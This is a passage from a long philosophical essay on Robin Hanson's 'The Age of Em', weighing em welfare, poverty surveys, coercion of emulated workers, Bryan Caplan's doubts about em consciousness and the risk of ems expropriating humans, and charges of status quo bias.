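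Suppose an hour of leisure is worth 1 and an hour of work is mildly unpleasant, at −0.25. Each spur remembers 16 hours of leisure and 8 of work, a day worth 16 − 2 = 14. But the leisure was lived only once, while the ten spurs worked 80 hours between them, so the total is 16 − 20 = −4. All ten could honestly report a good day even though the total was negative. Memories of leisure may make ems feel better while they work, and that counts, but they cannot make up for work that is still unpleasant with those memories. Hanson's case therefore depends heavily on the claim that ems enjoy their jobs.

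### "Poor Folks Do Smile"

Before the book, Hanson defended the em world with a simpler argument in a blog post, "Poor Folks Do Smile". He restates it in *Lift Up Your Eyes*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, for readers who keep asking why trillions of ems on near-subsistence wages don't horrify him. He says that poor lives usually contain plenty of joy and satisfaction, though less than rich ones, and that most lives in poor societies are well worth living. He suspects that readers find such abstract statements unconvincing, so he recommends a documentary about Haitians who find joy amid devastation, but admits he hasn't yet seen it.

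Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses surveys to argue that people who live in poverty don't share the romantic view that others sometimes have of it. This doesn't contradict Hanson, who already grants that the poor have less joy than the rich. His argument requires only that their lives be worth living.

Biswas-Diener and Diener (2001), in *Making the Best of a Bad Situation*, interviewed 83 very poor people in Calcutta who lived in slum housing, worked in the sex trade or slept on the streets. On average, they rated their lives slightly negatively overall but rated particular parts positively. They were less satisfied than better-off comparison groups but more satisfied than one might expect, which the researchers attributed partly to strong social ties.

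*High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with limited incomes* (Galbraith et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,966 people in Indigenous and local communities at 19 sites around the world. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, although most of the sites had estimated cash incomes below $1,000 per person a year.

The second result shows that people can be satisfied with very little money. It is weaker evidence about ems, because people in small-scale societies often get food, housing and company without paying for them, while an em has to work to an employer's requirements to rent everything it needs to exist. The people in Calcutta depended more directly on cash and were less satisfied. But they also faced illness, dirt and stigma, from which Hanson's ems would be largely free, so neither group combines an em's comfort with its working life.

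Satisfaction scales also have no agreed point that marks neutral welfare. Someone who answers 3 out of 10 may still be very glad to be alive, and someone who rates their life slightly negatively may not wish they had never lived. So these scores don't prove that the lives behind the Calcutta average had negative welfare, or that the others, at 6.8, had welfare far above neutral.

A change in income may affect happiness as much as its level does. Brookings' *Happy Peasants and Miserable Millionaires* discusses why some international surveys find a stronger link between income and happiness than earlier ones did. The newer data include more poor African countries and more former communist ones, where happiness fell during a painful economic transition. Falling or unstable incomes may therefore explain some of the unhappiness that a simple comparison attributes to poverty. If so, later ems who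 had only ever known low wages might be happier than that comparison suggests. The first ems would be worse off, because they would be copied from successful humans and would remember being rich before their pay collapsed.

The forum post *Is Kiryas Joel an Unhappy Place?* looks for a closer comparison in a poor, fast-growing Hasidic village in New York State. By 2005 the village had 18,300 inhabitants and was on course to double in size within a decade. The post asks whether its residents are unhappy, since they live nearer to Hanson's crowded future than most Americans do. One reader replied that this was like searching a billionaires' country club for the member whose circumstances most resemble a beggar's. The reply seems right, because a village inside a rich country has access to that country's hospitals, food and public money, whatever its own income.

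Another reader doubted that anyone at a true Malthusian limit smiles. But subsistence is only the living standard at which a population stops growing, and it can be fairly comfortable if something other than hunger holds numbers down. The economic historian Gregory Clark has argued that infanticide in China and poor sanitation in England held numbers down, which left more for the survivors. The price of hardware, rather than hunger, limits the number of ems.

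### What people would give up to avoid poverty

Years of life are a better unit than satisfaction scores for finding the zero point of well-being, because they allow a comparison with not being alive. In *For Shorter or Poorer*, Decerf, Sterck and Hoy (2025) asked nearly 20,000 people in Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to imagine having a painless disease that would kill them in 4, 10 or 20 years. A drug would give them extra years, but paying for it would leave them below the poverty line for the rest of their lives. The researchers varied the number of extra years and asked whether people would take the drug.

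The answers reveal how much of a year's welfare people think poverty removes. Call this fraction θ, and let a year out of poverty be worth 1, so that a year in poverty is worth 1 − θ. Without the drug, a person has D years worth 1 each. With it, they have D + N years worth 1 − θ each. If they give future years the same weight as present ones, they should take the drug when

(D + N)(1 − θ) > D, which is the same as θ < N/(D + N)

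Someone with 10 years left to live who would accept 10 more, on the condition that they spend all 20 in poverty, must think that poverty removes less than half of a year's value, while anyone who would refuse must think it removes at least half.

Across all seven countries, the mean of θ was 0.71 and the median 0.95, so a year in poverty is worth 29% of an ordinary year by the mean and only 5% by the median. If an ordinary human year has a welfare of 8, as in the earlier arithmetic, a year in poverty has a welfare of about 2.3 by the mean or 0.4 by the median. In the survey's second wave, which covered Colombia, Indonesia and the United States, the median implies that more than half of respondents would rather live 4 more years at their present standard than 44 in poverty.

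People gave similar answers about others, with 67% saying that most of their compatriots would choose a life free from poverty that ended at 50 over a life of poverty that ended at 75. The result does not seem to come from a failure to picture poverty. In five of the countries, the researchers showed about a third of respondents photographs of homes at the relevant income levels, and this made little difference. A separate version of the question, in which the drug cost half the household's income, gave lower estimates, mostly around 0.5. Decerf and colleagues treat these as lower bounds because halving an income usually does less damage than a fall into poverty.

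The survey is good evidence that people regard poverty as a very large loss, but it cannot show whether the average poor year is better or worse than being dead. The reported average is above zero, which would support Hanson if the method allowed a negative result. Decerf and colleagues assume that a year in poverty is never worse than a year of being dead, so θ cannot exceed 1 and the average cannot fall below zero. They assign a θ of exactly 1 to people who say that life in poverty would not be worth living and who refuse the drug every time. If some of those people think such a life would be much worse than none, their answers count as zero when they should lower the average.

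Respondents also had to imagine poverty, and most of them were not poor. The poverty line they had in mind ranged from $950 per person a year in Nigeria to $16,800 in the United States. An American at that line would rarely starve, so Americans who refused may have feared losing a home, a neighbourhood and a position among friends. Nigerians, the poorest respondents on average, thought least badly of poverty, with a mean θ of 0.56. But Indians gave almost the same answers as Americans, so the survey doesn't clearly show that poverty seems worse to people further from it. A typical em would never have had the comforts these respondents may have feared losing, except in memories from its human original.

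### Wanting to live and living well

Selection poses a harder problem because it affects the evidence ems themselves could give. The copying that drives down wages also fills the population with ems who, in Hanson's 1994 phrase, value life "even when life is hard or short". A participant in an online forum objected that this shows only what ems would want. People can want to continue painful, miserable lives, and selecting for that desire need not make the lives any less miserable.

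Some neuroscience supports this objection. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish "wanting", the motivation to pursue something, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in the relevant brain regions will starve beside their food, but they still show facial expressions of pleasure when they taste sugar. Mice with unusually high dopamine work harder for a sweet reward without showing more enjoyment of it. Addicts often describe cravings that grow while the pleasure fades. An em could likewise have a strong drive to work and to be copied without enjoying its work or its life.

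Other participants answered that wanting to live is some evidence of a good life, and that wanting more copies or a faster speed would be stronger evidence. The critic then asked what could count as evidence of a bad life. If ems who want copies make more copies of themselves, the population will be full of ems who want copies, however bad conditions are.

If selection makes ems more likely to want to go on living, that desire can become much weaker evidence that their lives are good. Suppose that, without selection, 95% of people with good lives and 40% of people with bad lives want to go on. If someone is equally likely to have either kind of life, learning that they want to go on raises the probability that their life is good from 50% to about 70%. If selection raises the two figures to 99.9% and 99%, learning this raises the probability only to 50.2%, so even a trillion ems all saying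 they want to live would be almost no evidence that their lives are good.

The first ems would be copied from human beings, in whom wanting and liking usually go together. Suppose employers pick the thousand people with the strongest drive to work out of ten billion. Their drive would be at least about 5.2 standard deviations above average. If drive and enjoyment of work follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5, these people would on average enjoy work about 2.6 standard deviations more than the typical person, or more than about 99.5% of humanity does. The correlation is a guess, and it might not hold at such extremes. Still, choosing people for their drive should also tend to select people who enjoy their work, as long as the two are positively correlated.

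This makes Hanson's position stronger for the scenario he describes, in which engineers can make only small changes to a human mind, but it is less reassuring about what comes later. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, explores futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates the kinds of beings worth caring about. The summary of his later book in *Superintelligence 18* adds that minds might eventually stop being conscious altogether if conscious minds were not the most effective way to earn wages. Whether happiness survives competition depends on how it affects work. One participant in the forum discussion noted that making miserable workers a little happier doesn't seem to make them less productive today. If that remained true, there would be no selection pressure against happiness, and drug-like tweaks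 might even increase it.

The wish to go on living is an imperfect guide to whether a life is good in ordinary human lives too. In another online discussion of the subject, a 56-year-old translator could not say whether the good in their life so far had outweighed the bad. They did not want to die, because they had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and they thought dying would probably be nasty. But if someone proposed creating another person to live the same life from the start, they would ask why on earth anyone would want to. This matters for ems because an em that refuses to switch itself off is deciding whether to continue a life, and the total-utilitarian argument is about whether to create one.

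An em's wish to keep living might be better evidence that it is content than a human's is. Hanson expects ems to fear the end of a particular copy much less than people fear death, so fear of dying would explain less of their wish to continue. This weaker fear also fits poorly with the picture of miserable ems who cling to life however bad it is.

How much the distinction matters depends on the theory of welfare. An em who craves a joyless life is badly off if only pleasant and unpleasant experience counts, but may be doing well if a good life means getting what one wants. One participant in the forum discussion described days that were miserable 95% of the time and all right the rest, yet still seemed acceptable in the end. A total utilitarian would count such a day as a loss if they measured welfare by pleasure, but as a small gain if they measured it by the person's own considered verdict.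 With a trillion ems whose welfare is near zero, the choice of measure could determine whether total welfare is positive or negative.

### Whether owners would motivate ems with pain

The ems discussed so far agreed to their jobs. Caplan asks on Econlib why anyone who controls an em would not use hunger, exhaustion and pain to make it work harder, since a computer could produce all of them on demand. The book's answer is that employers in advanced economies almost never inflict pain, which suggests that it does little to motivate skilled workers. Caplan thinks this evidence shows only that free workers can quit, since an employer who hurt them would lose them. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and Caplan argues that the fear of execution made them work extremely hard and build a bomb quickly.

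Hanson replied that he had not ruled out slavery among ems, but had argued that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be slaves. Most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong, and today's slaves are not known for high productivity. He says that research on motivation finds threats of pain useful only for the most routine and physical labour, and that employers use other means to get creativity, careful thought or initiative. He thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and doubts that torture would make such people more productive in the long run.

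Caplan argued on Econlib that if ems were not free to quit, conditions would be ideal for ruling them by fear. He did not count the low output of Soviet and Nazi camps against this view, because the camps' main purpose was to crush enemies. He also gave an economic reason why past slave owners had mixed threats with rewards. An owner who doesn't know how much a slave can produce may set the quota too high and punish people who did their best. A threat to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, for example, would mean killing 90% of the workforce. Caplan expected em owners to know much more about what each worker could produce, because they could compare an em with thousands of near-identical copies.

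Caplan's information argument implies that owners would seldom have to torture ems, though he doesn't draw this conclusion. If owners could set quotas accurately, nearly all ems would meet them, and the ems would suffer more from constant fear than from torture. Instead of punishing an em that is doing badly, an owner could also stop it and start a fresh copy from a time when it was doing well.

Stalin's atomic bomb project is weak evidence for either side. The scientists worked under threat, but they also had designs stolen from the Americans, enormous resources and the prospect of lavish rewards, and many were patriots who had just lived through a German invasion. Nobody can say how fast they would have worked without the fear. But the project is evidence against any claim that terror makes difficult intellectual work impossible.

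In a competitive market, a fairly small effect of fear on productivity, in either direction, could determine how trillions of ems live. Hanson argued that slavery saves an owner little when free ems already work for roughly what they cost to run, but Caplan's owner profits from extra effort. If an em costs 100 a year and produces 100, an owner who could raise its output by 10% through fear would make 10 a year on each em, while other employers made almost nothing. The practice would spread quickly unless the law stopped it. If fear lowered output by 10%, the owner would lose 10 a year on each em and soon go out of business.

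Caplan's two criticisms are also hard to reconcile. If employers copied only humble workaholics who serve without complaint, they would have little need for threats. The danger is greatest for ems who have valuable skills but do not want to use them for the person in control. Hanson recognises this danger and expects ems to fear the theft of a copy of their minds more than the end of the copy they are, partly because a stolen copy could end up destitute or tortured. Even a small minority of such victims could turn the total negative, as in the earlier arithmetic.

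Free ems are much better placed than enslaved ones. In the *Superintelligence 18* discussion, the participant who seems to be Hanson insisted that earning a low wage is "just not like being a slave", since most people in history were poor and few lived as slaves do. Another participant doubted that the difference was so large, because poor people must also do work they hate to survive, and some slaves had better food and housing than the free poor. In the em world, the difference is that free ems can leave. One with a little money saved can retire at a very slow speed, and one without savings can choose to end. An employer who wants to keep a free em, unlike a slave's owner, therefore has to offer it something better than those options.

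### Ems who are glad to serve

Suppose that selection works as well as Hanson hopes and employers never need to use force. According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom raises the possibility that digital minds would live much like slaves and that selection would produce minds who like it. A total utilitarian who measures welfare by experience would not object to this. Others may think that one can wrong a perfectly happy person, in which case a trillion contented ems would not be enough to make the em world acceptable.

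Bradley and Saad (2025) raise a related problem in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*. They argue that if AI systems merit moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to keep them from threatening humanity without mistreating them. Creating systems that want to do what people ask may not solve this problem, because a desire that someone instils for their own benefit seems a poor justification for the treatment it makes welcome. If a company raised children to love factory work and then gave them factory jobs, few people would regard the children's enthusiasm as a full defence.

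Ems differ from those children because employers in Hanson's scenario mostly copy people who already love work, rather than instilling that love in them. The workaholic lawyer loved the law before the scan, for her own reasons, and her copies love it for the same reasons. The objection has more force when employers shape an em's youth or adjust its mind to make it more willing. Hanson expects some of both, since he describes training designed to raise productivity and a search for useful mind tweaks.

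Even without tampering, consent is less secure than it may seem, because the original agrees to the copying but the copy does the work. A participant in the reading group pointed out that the easiest people to persuade would be egoists who don't identify with their copies. They would accept almost any terms, because they would expect someone else to live under them. But the copy would also be an egoist, and it would have to live under those terms itself. It would remember agreeing to them, and might bitterly resent having done so.

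Employers would have some reason to avoid people whose copies would be resentful, since those copies would work poorly. They would do better with someone who thinks ahead to the copy's life and would be willing to live it. Her consent counts for more, because she considered the copy's interests and the copy still agrees after waking. If the copy can also leave when she changes her mind, it is hard to call her work servitude, however long her hours are. If she cannot leave, her contentment makes her life better but does not give her employer a right to keep her there.

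## Bryan Caplan's objection that ems are not our descendants

Caplan doubts that an em feels anything, and every claim that an em would be content assumes that it does. He and Hanson are colleagues in economics at George Mason University, and in June 2016 they argued publicly about whose future *The Age of Em* describes. On 1 June, the book's release day, Caplan praised it on Econlib as "hard social science fiction", meaning fiction that has to fit known social science as well as known physics. But he complained that Hanson kept "stubbornly sidelining" biological humans, the creatures his readers care about.

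### The word "descendants"

Early in the book, Hanson tells readers who see no point in imagining the lives of their descendants to stop there, since he offers little else. Nearly everything after that is about ems. A week after the book's release, Caplan objected on Econlib that "descendants" means biological humans to him and, he believed, to almost everyone. He took Hanson's use of the word as a sign that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson says he is leaving aside whether ems are conscious, but Caplan thought Hanson assumes throughout the book that ems are as human as its readers. Caplan argued that an author who really had no opinion would have given half the book to the biological humans who live through the em era. In a summary for Econlib a few days later, he estimated that these humans got about 2% of it.

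Hanson answered that these were complaints about language and emphasis. He said nobody would want to read a book that always replaced "people" with a phrase about machines that act like people. He also said that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so giving them equal treatment would have meant a very short book. In his rejoinder on Econlib, Caplan called this explanation bizarre, because Hanson himself forecasts that humans will become fabulously rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would become of their religion, politics and competition for status.

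Caplan's test of neutrality is too strict. Hanson set out to describe an unfamiliar society, and an author can give a group most of the pages without thinking that it matters most. The era also lasts only a year or two of calendar time, so there may not be much to say about human family size. But Caplan has a point about the word "descendants". Calling ems "your descendants" encourages readers to care about them as they would about their grandchildren. If most ems are copies of about a thousand people, almost no reader will have many em descendants, even if a copy counts as one. The word fits only if it means the successors of humanity as a whole, and Caplan disputes that ems would be successors in any sense worth caring about.

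Caplan also disliked Hanson's description of humans as "marginalized". He wrote that nobody would call foragers and subsistence farmers marginalized if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets, and that nobody pities General Motors' main shareholders because they don't assemble the cars. Hanson said he had borrowed the wording from people who complained after his talks that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action.

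### Three questions and three scores

In an Econlib post on 13 June 2016, Caplan asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise). Hanson answered in the comments. He inferred from the third question that Caplan wanted the total value of the entire future, so he reinterpreted the first question to match.

| Caplan's question | What Hanson scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Earth as it currently exists | Humans continue without ems or any other AI until they naturally go extinct | 2 |
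| The Age of Em as Hanson describes it | Civilisation reaches the em stage and has a decent chance of continuing further | 5 |
| The Age of Em if it ends in human extinction within one calendar year | Civilisation reaches the em stage, and biological humans go extinct a year later | 4.9 |

Hanson's scores of 2 for today's world and 5 for the em world therefore cover everything that happens afterwards, not just life today or an em's working day. He says he scored the em world higher because it has a better chance of a long future.

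Only the differences between these scores can be compared, because 0 stands for the worst case and not for an absence of value, so 4.9 doesn't mean 98% of the value of 5. Losing all biological humans lowers the score by 0.1, while reaching the em stage raises it by 3, thirty times as much. Someone who held these scores and maximised the expected score would accept certain human extinction in return for a slightly better chance of reaching the em stage, though Hanson doesn't draw this conclusion himself. For example, a 50% chance of reaching it with humans surviving has an expected score of 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5. If reaching it made extinction certain, a chance of about 51.7% would give the same expected score, since 2 + 0.517 × 2.9 is also about 3.5.

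Caplan reported the scores the next day on Econlib (2016) and said they were what he had expected and feared. He wasn't worried that robots would wipe out mankind, but he thought that if they did, it would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and "an infinite population of ems would not mitigate this unparalleled disaster". He was sure Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and could not understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile that horror with his optimism about the distant future.

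Hanson replied in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the total value of the future universe is huge, as he thinks it is. If the three points between 2 and 5 stand for 3 × 10^20 good lives, for example, a tenth of a point stands for 10^19, a billion times a human population of ten billion. This fairly answers the charge of indifference. But Caplan is appalled that Hanson puts ems without humans at 4.9 and humans without ems at 2, and the reply doesn't change that ranking, because the gain from reaching the em stage is still thirty times larger than the harm.

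One reader asked Caplan to imagine waking up tomorrow to find everyone in the world downloaded into computers, mentally unchanged and with cheap robot bodies. Biological humans would be extinct. Caplan would consider everyone dead, while someone who thinks people survive uploading would count no deaths.

### Whether ems are conscious

Caplan agrees that the dispute depends on whether ems are conscious. He wrote on Econlib in August 2016 that if ems imitate thoughts and feelings but have none, then talk of their welfare is nonsense, and preferring trillions of them and no humans to the present world could be "the greatest normative error ever made". In that case, ems add nothing to the total-utilitarian sum however many there are, so his remark about an infinite population follows. If ems are conscious, the remark is far more extreme. It would mean that no amount of happiness among minds just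 like human ones could make up for any part of the loss of humans, and Caplan offers no argument for that.

He allows that he may be wrong about consciousness, and with so many ems, even a small chance that they are conscious matters. In the earlier example, ten billion humans had a total welfare of 80 billion and a trillion ems had 1,000 billion. If ems have a probability p of being conscious, their expected welfare is p × 1,000 billion, which exceeds the humans' 80 billion when p is above 8%. A total utilitarian who goes by expected welfare could therefore think that ems probably feel nothing and still rank ems without humans above humans without ems.

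In the comments under Caplan's verdict, Hanson said that such horror makes sense only to people who reserve consciousness and moral value for creatures made of many atoms with "exactly eight protons" in the nucleus, meaning oxygen, which makes up most of a human body by weight. He called this "a bizarrely numerological moral theory". His argument works against anyone who grants that an em feels what a human feels and still gives its feelings no weight. Caplan doesn't grant this, because he thinks that brains produce minds and sees no reason to believe that computers do. His view is no more numerological than saying that copper conducts electricity and rubber doesn't, a difference that also comes down to their atoms.

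Caplan's own argument starts from the problem of other minds. Nobody observes anyone else's feelings, so we have to infer them, and plenty of things, such as diaries, display feelings without having any. *War and Peace* expresses more complex thoughts than any mouse, but the mouse is the conscious one. Caplan concludes that a machine's acting as if it had feelings is not enough to show that it has them. A reader answered that ems would also process information exactly as he does. That seems right, and it distinguishes ems from Caplan's examples, because an em reproduces the process that led a person to say something and not just the words.

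Caplan and Hanson had already argued about whether copying the process is enough. In Bet On It's *What's Really Wrong With Cryonics*, Caplan recalls telling Hanson that an upload is "merely a simulation" and asking whether Hanson would still be alive if someone uploaded him and then blew his biological head off with a shotgun. Hanson said that he would just have got smaller. In Overcoming Bias' *Philosophy Kills*, Hanson explained that people don't notice their bodies constantly replacing their atoms because all anyone has ever felt is the signals passing between brain cells. A person would therefore feel no difference if new parts sent each other the same signals.

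Caplan replied on Econlib that nobody can see pain through a microscope. He thought that if neurology teaches anything here, it is that feelings require a biological brain. He saw no more reason to infer that a simulated brain is conscious than to infer that pouring it over a fire would put the fire out. This comparison assumes that consciousness is like wetness, which a simulated storm doesn't produce, rather than like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. Hanson thinks minds are like the calculator, and in a passage that Caplan quotes on Econlib (2012), he says that a mind is "literally a signal processing system". Caplan complained that Hanson uses the term so broadly that a rock would qualify, in which case we learn nothing about minds from it.

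Functionalism is the view that consciousness depends only on how a system's parts work together, whatever they are made of. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which defends a non-physicalist view of mind, presents the best-known argument for functionalism as a challenge to answer. In this argument, a surgeon replaces one neuron with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did, and the change is too small to affect the patient's experience. The surgeon repeats this until no neurons are left. Each step preserves the brain's function, so the finished silicon brain should be conscious too.

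Several of Caplan's readers asked him when in this process he expected consciousness to disappear. Another pointed out that replacing neurons with lumps of plastic would eventually kill the patient, even though no single lump would have a noticeable effect. Many negligible changes can therefore add up to a large one, so the step-by-step reasoning proves nothing by itself. But the patient with plastic would visibly fail long before the end, while the patient with chips would go on talking and working as before.

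The philosopher David Chalmers used that difference to build a stronger version. If experience faded as the chips went in, then at some stage a fully rational patient would sincerely describe vivid colours and sharp pains while having hardly any experience. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that a rational person could be so wrong about their own mind. A commenter on Bet On It recalled a variant by the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which the patient can flip a switch to change part of the brain between tissue and computer and check that everything feels the same.

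Asking the patient can't settle whether anything changed. The chips do whatever the neurons would have done, so the patient will report no change either way. A respondent in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving bodies or brains for later revival, similarly pointed out that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would by definition stay enthusiastic. The replacement argument then rests on Chalmers's point about how strange the alternative would be, which is a good reason to expect ems to be conscious but not proof.

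Dualism is compatible with conscious ems. Caplan's *Solving the Mind-Body Problem*, a student paper from 1992, describes the mind as separate from the brain but dependent on it, as a building depends on its foundation. Caplan suggests it may be a brute fact that a working brain comes with a mind, in which case the same could be true of a working emulation. In *Beware Concept Intuitions*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accuses him of ruling out conscious emulations only because "mind" and "matter" strike him as categories that cannot overlap. Chalmers also doubts that physical facts alone can explain experience, but he thinks the right organisation would produce it in silicon.

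More specific doubts concern what an emulation would leave out. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) discusses critics who think neuroscience has paid too much attention to neurons' electrical firing and too little to the brain's chemistry and physical structure. If they are right, a conscious emulation may only need to include more detail, or it may be that no computation is enough for consciousness. Another objection is that consciousness depends on the intrinsic nature of the brain's material, so even a structurally perfect copy in another material would feel nothing.

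The difference between these doubts matters in practice for ems. Engineers have to model any chemical process that affects how a person thinks and acts, because an em without it would do its job badly. But they have no commercial reason to include a process that affects only whether there is any experience, since neither employers nor customers would notice that it was missing.

The replacement argument also doesn't fully extend to Hanson's ems, because each chip in the surgeon's patient is a physical object wired to its neighbours, whereas an em's neurons are data that a processor updates. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to a system's physical causal structure, so it implies that a conventional computer could run a perfect emulation with almost no consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block raised a related objection by imagining the population of China exchanging radio signals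 in the pattern of a brain's neurons. Few people believe that this would create an extra mind that could feel pain. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) defends conscious simulations against both objections without claiming that every simulation is conscious. It requires a simulation to reproduce any physical structure that matters to consciousness, and it rules out an unfamiliar system like Block's only if the system's parts don't really carry out the computation.

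A large 2020 survey asked philosophers whether "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)" is survival or death (wording from PhilPeople's *Survey questions*). About 54% chose or leaned towards death and about 27% towards survival. The question concerns whether the original person lives on, so this result does not necessarily support Caplan. A philosopher can answer "death" and still think that the em is a new conscious person whose welfare would count in full. Asked whether some future AI systems will be conscious, about 39% chose or leaned towards yes and about 27% towards no.

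Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, show how easily common principles lead to Hanson's ranking. If moral concern should be proportional to a creature's capacity for pleasure and pain, and an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity, then the world's roughly 10^19 insects together count for as much as 10^13 humans, about a thousand times the number alive. Both philosophers agree that some widely held principles imply that humanity deserves far lower priority than it gets. One is tempted to accept that conclusion, while the other would rather give up or qualify the principles. Caplan's fear of a great normative error is a form of caution about sacrificing humans for things that may not be conscious, but the two philosophers warn that appealing to caution cannot settle such cases, since one can also be cautious about harming minds that may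 be conscious.

### A small risk repeated a hundred times

Caplan also asked what would happen to biological humans if ems were as human as Hanson assumes. Hanson hopes that ems would leave human property alone, but they would live through millennia in one human year. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan argued in his main critique on Econlib, the chance per human year would be around 40%. His figure implies about 100 generations:

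1 − (1 − 0.005)^100 = 1 − 0.606 ≈ 39%

Over a two-year era the risk would be about 63%. This depends on the number of generations in a year. A hundred generations of 25 years take 2,500 subjective years, but Hanson's typical em experiences about 1,000 in a calendar year. That makes 40 generations and a risk of 18%, which is still alarming for a single year.

The formula also has the same risk in every generation, independent of the others. Caplan thinks the risk would grow, since ems would soon develop their own identity and social network and would vastly outnumber humans who owned most of the wealth and contributed no work. But the risks could also be linked across generations in a way that lowers the total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that ems are the kind of people who would rob humans, with a 5% risk in each generation, and a 90% chance that they never would. The risk in the first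 generation is still 0.5%, but over 100 generations it comes to only about 10%, because most of the uncertainty is about what ems are like, and that doesn't grow with the number of generations.

Hanson did not dispute this arithmetic, and answered only that "a reasonable hope" is very different from "don't worry". Caplan asked whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. The question was fair, because Hanson's hope rests on shared courts, banks and markets, and by this arithmetic they would have to last far longer, in em time, than most human institutions have.

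### Why Caplan hopes the em era comes

Still, Caplan ends his main critique by hoping that the Age of Em arrives, though he thinks it "astronomically unlikely". He uses the expropriation calculation to warn about ems with human ambitions, but he doesn't expect people to make such ems. He expects people to copy the most docile workers they can find, while humans stay in charge of politics and business and enjoy immense prosperity. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend anything on frightening them. He thinks most people would feel no sympathy that might stop them, because they would regard ems much as they regard videogame characters.

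On Econlib (2016), Caplan placed the book at the 20th percentile for accuracy among social scientists given the same task, because he thinks so much depends on the ems' docility. He placed it at the 99th percentile or higher for its number of forecasts. Hanson replied in *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, that he couldn't see how falling wages, the size of em cities or the use of spurs depended on the ems' personalities. He then challenged Caplan to check five random pages. By Hanson's count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on the same blog, Caplan disputed 12 of 19 usable claims, and half of those disputes came from the assumption that ems are robot-like.

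Hanson has a better objection in *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias. The first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either be volunteers who regarded ems as human and expected decent treatment, or be killed against their will. Such volunteers would be unlikely to sign up for slavery. But after the scan they would depend on the law to enforce any promises made to them, and Caplan expects the law not to recognise ems as people.

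His favourable verdict, like his horror at Hanson's scores, depends on ems feeling nothing. He concedes in his summary that if they are conscious, their lives will be "hard, if not hellish". Suppose cheap em labour raises the welfare of ten billion humans from 8 to 10, a gain of 20 billion, and a trillion enslaved ems would each have a welfare of −1 if they were conscious. The expected loss is then larger than the gain if the chance that they are conscious is above 2%. Truly docile ems might be content with their work and have positive welfare, but then they too would be people whose lives count.

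## The charge of status quo bias and how philosophers test it

Caplan's case against the em world depends on ems feeling nothing. Many readers dislike that world even assuming ems feel everything people feel. Hanson explains this reaction in the introduction to his book, where he tells readers that they probably feel superior to their ancestors and would shudder at how those ancestors thought about slavery, war, marriage and sanitation. He expects future people to differ from his readers about as much, and therefore to do many things his readers will think are wrong.

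"Status quo bias" is a natural name for this reaction, but Hanson doesn't use the phrase in that introduction, his TED talk or his reply to Alexander. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) apply it to people who oppose the genetic enhancement of intelligence. They thank Hanson for his comments, but they apply their test to intelligence, not ems. Anyone who accuses critics of the em world of status quo bias is therefore combining Hanson's history with Bostrom and Ord's diagnosis.

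Hanson's own charge is milder. In a passage quoted on Slate Star Codex, he accepts that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values. But he advises them to first look at it in detail from a typical em's point of view, see what ems enjoy and take pride in, and listen to what ems would criticise about the present. Bostrom and Ord, by contrast, define status quo bias as an irrational preference, so anyone who has it is making a mistake.

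### Foragers, farmers and ems

In Hanson's account, foragers lived in bands of roughly 20 to 50 people, shared food, and enforced norms against bragging, violence and giving orders. Farming began about 10,000 years ago and required people to stay in one place, respect property and do tedious work. These habits felt wrong to foragers, and Hanson thinks societies made them acceptable through strong pressure to conform and religions with moralising gods. Farmers came to value self-control, politeness and bravery in war, and they lived with slavery and rigid classes.

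Industry then made people rich enough to resist those pressures. Hanson thinks they have since drifted back towards forager values, with more leisure, art, democracy and sexual freedom. Work is an exception, because schools and firms have taught people to accept more ranking and orders than most farmers would have.

Ems would be poor again, so Hanson expects them to return to farmer values. Overcoming Bias' *Forage vs Farm Future* suggests that stoicism, self-sacrifice and religion could help ems accept the lives their economy requires. For example, religious ems might more readily accept deletion when a more efficient version of themselves arrives. One reader doubted this because religious ems might worry more about eternal damnation.

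Caplan disputes the link between wealth and values, writing on Econlib that rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he had cited studies comparing nations and explained what kind of conservatism he meant. The charge against critics of the em world can hold whoever is right, because it depends only on values differing greatly between eras.

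### The argument step by step

Hanson doesn't number his premises, but his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. People in earlier eras would have recoiled from the eras that came after them.
2. Their recoil was poor evidence that the later eras were bad.
3. Values change between eras mostly because people adapt to new conditions, and much less because they learn moral truths.
4. Modern readers recoil from the em world for the same kinds of reasons.
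5. So their recoil is poor evidence that the em world would be bad.

Hanson weakens the first premise himself. In his TED talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, he says that people from thousands of years ago would have loved or hated the modern world depending on the first few things they heard about it. That seems plausible, but it counts against quick approval as much as quick disgust. Someone who likes the em world because it has beautiful virtual homes and no disease has also judged it on the first few things they heard.

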